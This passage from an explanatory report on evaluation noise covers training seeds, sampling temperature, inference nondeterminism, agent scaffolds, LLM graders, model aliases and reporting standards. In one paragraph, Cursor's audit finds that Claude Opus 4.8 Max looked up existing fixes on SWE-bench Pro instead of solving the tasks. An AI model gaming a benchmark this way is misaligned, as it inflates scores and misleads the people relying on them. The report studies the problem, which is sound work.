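The second term in the denominator is the combined variance from settings, seeds and everything unexplained. On the cited scale, values of φ below 50% are poor and values from 75% to 90% are good. But φ depends on the test as well as on the training. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between settings and 4 points from unexplained causes. If the standard deviation between texts is 10 points, φ is 100/120, or 83%. If it is only 4 points, φ is 16/36, or 44%. The training noise is the same in both cases, so the variance due to settings and seeds is more informative than φ.

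### Varying everything at once

Most teams that can do several small runs change only the starting weights between them. Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing all the random choices in training gives a better estimate of performance for the same amount of compute.

Their ideal measurement redraws the data, the starting weights and the data order for every repeat, and also repeats the search for settings. With 100 repeats, this took 1,070 hours. Searching once and using the same settings in all 100 repeats took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction. Because the time is saved by not repeating the search, the single-search version takes 21 hours whether the team redraws only the starting weights or also the data and the data order.

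Reusing the settings has a price, because the repeats then have something in common and their errors are correlated. If one score has variance V and the average correlation between two repeats is ρ, the average of k repeats has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

More repeats shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, the average of 100 repeats has a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the average of two independent repeats. Holding more choices fixed, such as the data order or the test examples, makes the scores look steadier but raises the correlation, because those choices then affect every run in the same way and averaging can't remove their effect.

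On the five tasks, 100 repeats that changed only the starting weights were equivalent to at most about two ideal measurements. The same number of repeats was equivalent to between two and ten when only the data changed, and to between two and 100, depending on the task, when everything except the settings changed.

The lesson applies only partly to large language models, because redrawing the data in these experiments also redrew the test examples. A team that reports scores on a public benchmark can't redraw the benchmark's questions. It can still change the starting weights, the data order and the sample of training text together in each run, as the pre-pretraining study did for weights and order.

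Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing. For each repeat, A and B should get the same new data split and, where possible, the same seeds, so that the random variation they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Sharing seeds for starting weights does no harm, but it helps little if the two recipes use different architectures.

### The chance that B beats A in one run

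The same paper estimates how often one run of B would beat one run of A, instead of testing whether B's average is higher. The estimate is the share of paired runs that B wins. The paper suggests declaring B better only if a 95% interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against noise, and the second rules out differences too small to matter. The researchers chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their tasks.

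Simulated comparisons show how often each rule goes wrong. Published improvements on these tasks averaged about two standard deviations between runs, so the simpler rules required a lead of that size. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs cut false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements, because a method that wins three times in four leads by only about one standard deviation, short of the threshold. The probability rule, also with 50 runs, gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. The comparison is a little unfair to averages, as the paper acknowledges, because the fixed threshold causes most of the misses and a t-test would adjust that threshold.

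For a false-positive rate of 5% and a 5% chance of missing a real difference, the number of runs of each recipe is

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma - 0.5)}\right)^2$$

where γ is the probability to detect. For γ = 0.75 this gives 29 runs, and for γ = 0.55 more than 700. If B's true lead is 0.6 points and both recipes have a standard deviation of 0.3, one run of B beats one run of A 92% of the time, and the formula gives 11 runs. This is more than the four from the earlier formula because the error limits are stricter and because the rule uses only which score is higher, not by how much.

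The rule is unreliable with very few runs. The paper builds the interval by bootstrapping the pairs. If there are only three pairs and B wins them all, B also wins every pair in every resample, so the interval has no width and B counts as better under the rule. If the two recipes were equally good, B would still win all three pairs one time in eight. The paper recommends this bootstrap only for probabilities below 0.95.

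The probability that recipe B beats recipe A in a single run of each is useful even when a team can't estimate it well, because anyone who adopts B for a large model will probably train it once. If B leads by 0.6 points on average and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3, B is a safe choice. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it would win only about 66% of the time.

### When one seed is enough

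In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) considers one seed enough for acceptance length (how many tokens a model accepts at a time when a faster model drafts its text), but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

With k set to 1, the formula for the number of runs gives a true difference of about four standard deviations, so one run of each recipe is enough only when the difference is at least that large. Detecting a two-point gain this way requires a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less. In Shan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the averages over six benchmarks varied by about 0.4 points, so one run of each recipe could have detected a two-point gain. Many fine-tuning results vary far more. The Greek fine-tune had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so a single pair of runs would need a true difference of more than 17 points.

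This argument needs a value for the standard deviation, which a single seed can't provide. The value has to come from earlier runs of a similar recipe or from knowing what determines the quantity. For example, a model's memory use depends on its design and hardly at all on the seed. Acceptance length is harder to judge this way because it depends on the trained weights.

One run is also enough to show that something can happen. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, collapsed at step 30 of training. That run shows that the set-up can fail, but not how often. A single success also shows that a recipe can reach a given score.

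A ranking based on one seed can also change without retraining if the test is too small. In one of Verma's comparisons, the order of the candidates changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

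## Why the same trained model can score differently when tested again

If the team loads the saved weights of model A and tests it on the same 10,000 questions again, the score may not be 87.0%, even though the weights have not changed. Software writes the prompt, a server computes the answer, and a program or another model marks it, and each of these steps can vary. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an article from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, lists sampling methods, hardware, the agent's environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation.

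Some of this variation is random, raising the result on some questions and lowering it on others, so it mostly cancels out over 10,000 questions. Other changes, such as a new prompt, shift many answers in the same direction, and a larger test does not average out their effect.

### The prompt and the harness

The harness turns each question into the text that the model receives, adding instructions, labels for the answer options and perhaps some solved examples. The format can change the score. For example, the average MMLU score of the ten Llama models described earlier differed by almost 12 points between two formats of the same questions.

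*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) warns that rephrasing the prompt can be enough to reverse a ranking. It adds that standard confidence intervals ignore this variance, and that the problem gets worse with more data. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 86.7% with one prompt wording and 87.3% with another, equally reasonable one, and the team uses only one of them. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the score and contains the average of the two wordings 86% of the time. With a million questions, it extends only 0.07 points and almost never contains that average.

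For agents, the scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. They wrote nano-agent, a minimal scaffold, themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and the developers of the model DeepSWE-preview used it in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models solved, with the standard deviation over ten repeated tests.

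| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

At the usual temperatures, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 score about the same with R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 leads by 32 points with nano-agent. Training in R2E-Gym may have helped DeepSWE-preview there, but it can't explain why Devstral-2 did so much worse with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent.

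The harness also sets where an answer ends and what counts as one. If it stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, a model that reasons at length may be cut off before it gives its answer. Suppose model A reached the limit on 200 of the 10,000 questions and would have got half of them right with more room. Raising the limit would add one percentage point to its score, which is more than B's lead. The rules for finding the answer can also change the score. The failed Greek fine-tune often left out the requested final line. A harness that accepts only that line would mark all those answers wrong, while a more lenient one could recover some of them.

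A benchmark's questions sometimes change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken, so the same model would probably score differently on a repaired version. Even larger changes can go unnoticed when only the version number differs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists a score of 90.6 for its V4.1 Flash model on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and 30.0 on version 3.0.

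### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the temperature T:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 99% at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

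Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources of variance in Miller's formula *prediction noise*, which comes from randomness in a model's answers, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang measured both on a range of benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise.

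Wang's results also give a rough idea of how far a retest should move a score. If x is again a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, two attempts at that question have different outcomes with probability 2x(1 − x). Wang found that the values of x across a benchmark fit a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under that distribution most questions are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and the average is

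$$\mathbb{E}[2x(1-x)] = p(1-p)$$

For a model with 87% accuracy, a second test would change the result on a fraction 0.113 of the questions, or about 1,130 of 10,000. Each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √1,130/10,000, or 0.34 percentage points. Two tests of the same model would differ by 0.6 points or more about one time in 13.

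Models A and B must vary less than that between runs, because they disagree with each other on only 600 questions. The team's paired standard error of 0.24 already includes this variation, because every answer the team scored was one random draw.

Lowering the temperature mostly replaces prediction noise with data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was similar, as one would expect from Miller's true-or-false example. Averaging several answers per question reduces the total noise more. Wang estimates that on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison, but only by 2 to 4 points when the analyst both pairs the questions and averages the answers.

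Changing the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with nano-agent when Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but Devstral-2's score did not drop. So a team that sets the temperature to 0 to make its test repeatable may measure a different level of performance from the one users get.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Even at temperature 0, where no random draw takes place, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs. The usual explanation is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result, and that order could vary between runs because a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel. With ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

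Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) accepts that adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result, but disputes the common explanation that the order varies with which parallel calculation finishes first. The same processor can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. None of the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text depends on which calculation finishes first.

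The same model can score differently when tested again because a server handles its requests in batches with other people's, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the final digits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

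Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

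This is convincing evidence for the cause, because removing it removed all of the variation. The experiment does not show how much a benchmark score would move, because it used a single prompt and graded nothing, and both birthplaces are correct. Answers also have much less room to diverge on a test that asks for one letter than in an essay.

Producing identical output is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. The new kernels also don't guarantee the same output on a different type of processor or with another version of the software. Few users of a hosted model could make this change, because the provider runs the server.

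### How small differences grow in agents

An agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so one changed word can lead to a different command and then a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the complete test ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

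Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more consistent. In all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the usual setting. Ten tests give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't establish that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes them repeatable. Attempts did diverge later at temperature 0. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the typical first difference came at token 56, compared with token 5 at temperature 1.0.

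One pair of attempts at temperature 0 shows how a divergence in the model's output can decide the outcome. The task was to change a class in Django, a web framework. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

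Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement on these 500 tasks takes about nine complete tests of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

### Memory, time and access to the internet

An agent's score can also depend on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits. The harness and tasks stayed the same, but the model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

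The strictest setting gave each task only the resources that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any task that went over, even for a moment. As a result, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. Tripling the resources cut that share to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut infrastructure failures by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, so the extra memory must have let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

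The memory limit partly determines which skill the test measures. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. With little memory, the installation crashes before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit, but a tight one favours the second.

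Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Its staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when busy, but they haven't measured this. They advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

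A model's score can depend on what information it can access during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to audit attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It found that in 63% of the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the history of each code repository and restricted internet access. With the same weights, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

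Set-up failures can also remove problems from a test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

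### The grader

Software can check a multiple-choice answer against a key. For essays, summaries and safety tests, many teams use another language model as the grader, and its answers vary for the same reasons as the tested model's.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's ratings vary when it rates the same text again. They had four models rate 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, three times at each of five temperatures, with a top mark of 4. For ratings of how well a message describes what changed, GPT-4, which they used through a provider's interface, had an average standard deviation between repeats of 0.29 at temperature 0 and 0.28 at temperature 1. For Qwen2.5, an open model that they ran on their own server, the figures were 0.01 and 0.14.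 Setting the temperature to 0 therefore made Qwen2.5's ratings almost repeatable but did not make GPT-4's more consistent.

GPT-4's ratings were most consistent at temperature 0.25, where 906 of 1,200 pairs of repeated ratings were identical, 258 differed by one point and 36 by more. Zeng and colleagues call this 97% stable because they accept a one-point difference, which is generous on such a short scale. They also advise against reading anything into the difference between two models' averages of 3.78 and 3.71. Random variation in the ratings isn't the best reason for that advice, because the counts above imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 for a single rating and only about 0.03 for the difference between two averages over 400 messages.

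Grader bias is a better reason, because grading more messages doesn't reduce it. In the same study, GPT-4 reworded 342 of the messages, and the researchers checked that the meaning was unchanged. GPT-4 then rated its own versions 0.08 points higher on average than the human originals, which is more than the gap between 3.78 and 3.71.

A model used as a judge can change its pass-or-fail verdict when asked again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated a set of judgements and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of 29 questions.

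The temperature may not be what the team thinks it is. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute never set the grader's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdict on some items near the pass mark flipped up to about half the time. Even when Tamba made the grader take the top-scoring token every time, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. Because Tamba chose these items for being borderline, they don't show how often an ordinary verdict flips, but such items may decide the result of a safety test with a single pass mark.

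Running a grader several times in one afternoon can miss changes that appear over several days. Scale AI, which uses language models to compare versions of its customers' agents, reported in 2025 that the results of the same test could shift by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next.

### Names that point to changing weights

All of these effects can occur with fixed weights. Someone who tests a hosted model can't be sure that the weights are fixed, because the provider may use one name, called an *alias*, for a series of models. Google Cloud, for example, offers aliases for its Gemini models that always refer to the latest stable version.

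DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" used to call the company's V3 model in its non-thinking mode, according to the reference page *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)*. When DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, it pointed the name at the smaller of the two new models, V4-Flash, and announced that the name would stop working on July 24. A researcher who ran the same script in March and May would have tested two different models, and would have got an error in August.

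A more specific model name can still be ambiguous. DeepSeek later switched its V4-Flash API to a version labelled 0731, which has the same architecture and size as the preview but went through a new final stage of training. The company left the model in its app and on its website unchanged, so for a time "V4-Flash" could mean either of two sets of weights, depending on how users accessed it.

### Snapshots that providers withdraw

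Testing a snapshot avoids this problem while the provider keeps it running. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a snapshot dated September 29, 2025. On September 30, 2026, it notified developers that it would retire the model, and it did so on November 30. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own interface fail, so a score measured there in October can no longer be checked in the same way.

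In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retirement. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules, so a model may remain available there for longer, on different servers.

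OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Its o3 model and the first GPT-5 snapshots are due to shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the announcement. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems shorter than its own minimum. The recommended replacement is not always stable either. When OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, its *Deprecations* page recommended "gpt-5.1-chat-latest".

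A provider can remove a setting while the model is still available. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. Earlier versions already rejected any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. A test script that sets temperature 0 therefore fails on those models, and deleting that line makes the test run at the default temperature instead.

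Withdrawing a model that others use as a grader also affects the scores of the models it graded. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the two graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. A team that used either one to grade a benchmark will have to switch graders, and its new scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless it kept the earlier answers and regrades them with the new model. Models with public weights don't have this problem. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own machines, and others can still do the same.

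## What a report should state about the model and its settings

If someone retests model A and gets 85.5% instead of 87.0%, the cause could be the weights, the prompt, the server, the grader or a combination of them. They can find the cause only if the original report recorded all of these. Each item below can change a score or what it means.

### The model and where it ran

For a hosted model, a report should give the dated snapshot, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, because a provider can point an undated name at new weights. For a model with public weights, it should give the repository, the revision and ideally a *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does. The repository name is not enough, because the owner can replace the files. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science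 Research*, propose that researchers also archive the version they used under a permanent identifier, since hosting sites can disappear. However, one of their sample entries gives the version of Mistral-7B as "version accessed on date of analysis", so readers have to guess the revision.

The report should also say who ran the model and at what numerical precision. Many operators *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and different ways of doing this give different outputs. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting both the level, such as 8 bits, and the method. Their sample entry for a model on the researchers' own machine is one line with the name llama3.3, the tag 70b-instruct-q8_0 and a checksum. The tag gives the model's size, type of tuning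 and 8-bit precision. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model with a single command.

Access dates matter most for hosted models. If a study used an alias, the dates may be the only way to work out which weights it ran on. The server software can also change, even when the study used a dated snapshot. OpenAI returns a *system fingerprint*, a code that identifies the server's configuration, and Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting it. They note that it can only reveal a change, because users cannot request an old configuration.

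### How the model produced its answers

The report should state the settings used for *inference*, the step in which the model produces answers. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), the temperature, the limit on output tokens, and the reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. The report should also list any tools the model could use. If there was no system prompt, the report should state that, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there was none or the report left it out.

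Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report every setting they changed and recommend reporting the defaults too, since providers may change them later. For agents, they also include the list of tools, because the wording and even the order of the tool descriptions influence which tool a model picks.

A report should state whether a seed is the training seed or a sampling seed, which fixes the random choice of words during a test. A sampling seed makes tests of a self-hosted model easier to repeat, but OpenAI describes the effect on its hosted models only as "(mostly) consistent output".

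### The test

A benchmark's name doesn't fully identify the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, gives the example of ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a report should give the dataset's version, the split, the number of questions and any changes.

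The report should also give the harness version and the full prompts, including any solved examples. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that prompt format alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a model graded the answers, the report should include the grader's exact version, its prompt and some check against human graders, because changing the grader can change the score even when the answers stay the same.

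The number of answers per question is useful only together with the rule for combining them. Code benchmarks often use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model made n attempts at a task and c were correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With three correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%. "Ten attempts per task" could therefore go with either figure.

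The report should state how many questions crashed, were refused or had answers cut off by the token limit, and whether these were excluded or counted as wrong. If the team had dropped 100 questions that model B failed to finish, B's score would have been 88.5% (8,760 right answers out of 9,900).

### The training runs

A team that trained the model itself should describe the training data, including how it searched for copies of test questions, because this contamination can raise a score. It should also state how much computing it used, so that readers can estimate the cost of repeating the training and judge whether competing recipes had similar resources.

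The report should explain how the team chose the settings, including the number of trials for each recipe and the questions used to compare them. If the team tried 50 learning rates for recipe B and one for recipe A, B's lead may reflect the extra search.

The report should also give the number of training runs, including failed and abandoned ones, so that readers can tell a typical result from the best of several. It should state the rule for choosing the checkpoint, for example "the last checkpoint, as decided in advance".

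### What the error bar covers

For each error bar, a report should give its type, the number of repetitions and what changed between them, such as the questions, the model's answers, the prompt or the training seed.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The post doesn't discuss variation between training runs, which matters less to evaluators of finished models, its main audience.

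### Where the guidelines differ

Guidelines from several fields ask for many of the same items but differ in emphasis and in who can see the information. The table compares five of these guidelines. The last column refers to the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

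| Item | Baltes and colleagues, software engineering | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, political science | ISED, AI evaluators | McCaslin and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | EU form, model developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a hash or web address where available |
| Dates of use | Required | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Release dates only |
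| Inference settings | Required if changed, otherwise recommended | Yes | Yes | Methods of getting the best performance, and active safeguards | No |
| Prompts | All of them | Final prompt and a summary of the others | Yes, unless unsafe | In "sufficient detail" | No |
| Repeated tests | Recommended, with a reason for the number | Number of runs | Not listed | Number of runs | No |
| Uncertainty | Recommended | Spread of results over repeated tests | Confidence interval | Yes | No |
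| Training data | For fine-tuning | For any further training | No | No | Yes |

Baltes and colleagues separate what researchers "must" report from what they "should". Most of the "must" items concern the model and the prompts, while they say only that researchers "should" repeat experiments. A paper could therefore meet every requirement on the model and its settings and still report a score from a single test.

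Timoneda and Vallejo Vera count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, not identical output, so the original report has to describe that distribution. Suppose a retest of model A gives 86.6%. If the team reported only 87.0%, readers can't tell whether the gap is unusual. If it also reported a standard deviation of 0.2 points across ten tests with different sampling seeds, the retest is two standard deviations low and worth investigating.

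McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, go furthest on grading and interpretation. Their checklist covers how the graders worked, how people performed on the same test, and what result would show that a model does or does not have a dangerous ability. It rates the reporting, not the test, so a weak test can still get a high mark. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports on leading models from spring 2025, before the checklist came out.

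The EU form is the only one of the five that covers how a developer trained the original model, but it is not public. On request, developers who sign the code give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, the amount of training computation to two significant figures. National authorities can get the order of magnitude, and companies that build on the model don't get the figure. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and need only consider publishing it. The code exempts free and open-source models unless they pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The form has no field for benchmark scores, and a separate safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

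None of the five has an item for how many times the developer trained the model from scratch. The NeurIPS checklist comes closest because it has a question about computing used for unreported experiments. NeurIPS also sets a goal instead of a list of details. Authors don't have to release code, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results, even if the model is closed. This suits a conference with many kinds of papers, but it leaves authors to decide what counts as a way to do so.

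Medicine has its own guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that use language models to make predictions. Baltes and colleagues cite it as an example of how experts can develop such rules together, but they wrote separate guidelines because software engineering uses many more kinds of study.

### What researchers call essential and what they report

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) compares what reviewers want with what papers contain. The team wrote to 612 researchers who had served on the programme committees of three leading software engineering conferences. Of these, 105 responded, and the analysis covers the 89 who completed the survey and had reviewed papers on language models. The team also read 286 papers published at the same conferences since 2022.

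| Item | Researchers who call it essential | Papers that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 98% | 92% |
| Exact version | 82% | 16% |
| Exact prompts | 69% | 70%, in full or in part |
| Reason for the prompt's design | 55% | 59%, in full or in part |
| Prompts as a possible threat to the conclusions | 61% | 23% |

The largest gap in reporting is the exact model version. Korn and colleagues counted the version as reported only if a paper gave a dated snapshot or similar label, so "gpt-3.5" did not qualify. They suggest that some authors don't know that providers update models under the same name, or think the differences don't matter. Lack of space is a less convincing explanation here, because a date adds about ten characters to the model name, which nearly all the papers already give.

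The survey is limited because people interested in language models were probably more likely to respond, and because calling an item essential is easier than rejecting a paper that lacks it. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version as a minor revision in most cases. Most of the papers date from before mid-2024, so practice may have improved since. The survey didn't ask respondents to rate settings such as temperature, but five mentioned them anyway. About 70% of the papers gave at least one setting, most often the temperature.

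### Two entries from 2026

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) is a good example of how to report a model and its settings. The study tested how well eight language models can tell whether a piece of software design fulfils a written requirement. Its section on experimental settings, which follows recent guidelines, lists every model name, a temperature of 0, a limit of one output token, the testing period (February to May 2025) and the use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

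The names of the two Claude models include dates, but those of gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini and the two Gemini models do not, so an update during those four months could have gone unnoticed. Hosted models can change under the same name, as the paper acknowledges. The two Llama models have "Turbo" in their names, which suggests a version altered for speed, but the entry does not give their numerical precision or underlying provider.

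The number of repetitions is also unclear. The section on settings reports 25 runs for every prompt and pair of documents, but a later section reports five, raised to 25 when the differences between methods were small. Readers can't tell how many runs a particular ± is based on.

The one-token limit helps readers interpret one of the findings. While choosing a prompt, the authors tried telling the model to reason about the two documents before answering yes or no. Recall, the share of true links that the model found, was 0.56 with this instruction and 0.69 without it, so they concluded that the instruction did not help. But a model limited to one token can't write out any reasoning before its answer. If the limit also applied during prompt selection, as the paper implies, the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

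The paper's main dataset has 45 true links, and a fifth of the data went into the validation set used to compare prompts, so that set has about nine links. Recall of 0.56 is five links out of nine, and the winning prompt's 0.78 is seven. Repeating the test 25 times would average out the randomness in the model's answers but would not add any links.

*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) tested whether four models give worse advice when a question hints at the answer the user wants. The question was about fake bus stops, which some nursing homes install to calm residents with dementia who want to leave. Kolb wrote five versions, ranging from a neutral question to one from a ward manager who has already decided to install a bus stop. Each model answered each version five times, and another model scored the 100 answers on seven ethical criteria.

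The entry documents its prompts and grading well. It includes all five questions and the grader's instructions, and gives the temperatures used for the answers (0.7) and the grader (0). It also names the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the four models tested. Claude's scores showed the least clear decline as the pressure increased, so readers can ask whether the grader favoured answers like its own.

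Kolb lists Mistral's model as "mistral-large-latest", an alias that doesn't identify a specific version. This model had the most striking result, averaging 6.0 out of 7 on the neutral question and 0.2 on the one with the most pressure. The study dates from April 2026, which narrows down the possible versions, but the methods section gives no exact days.

For GPT-5, Kolb gives a dated snapshot but explains in a footnote that it comes from the current code and may not be the version tested in April. A reproducibility note describes the paper as a historical report and the code as a close reconstruction. These disclosures are honest and more useful than a precise but wrong label. Researchers should save the model name with each answer during the test, because it may be impossible to recover afterwards.

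### An entry for the team's two models

The team with recipes A and B could report its comparison as follows. All details beyond the scores are invented for the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Model A, revision 1, hash 7c41e9; model B, revision 1, hash b2d05f; both archived under permanent identifiers |
| Server and precision | Our own server with H100 processors, 16-bit weights, inference software version 2.3 |
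| Dates of testing | October 12 and 13, 2026 |
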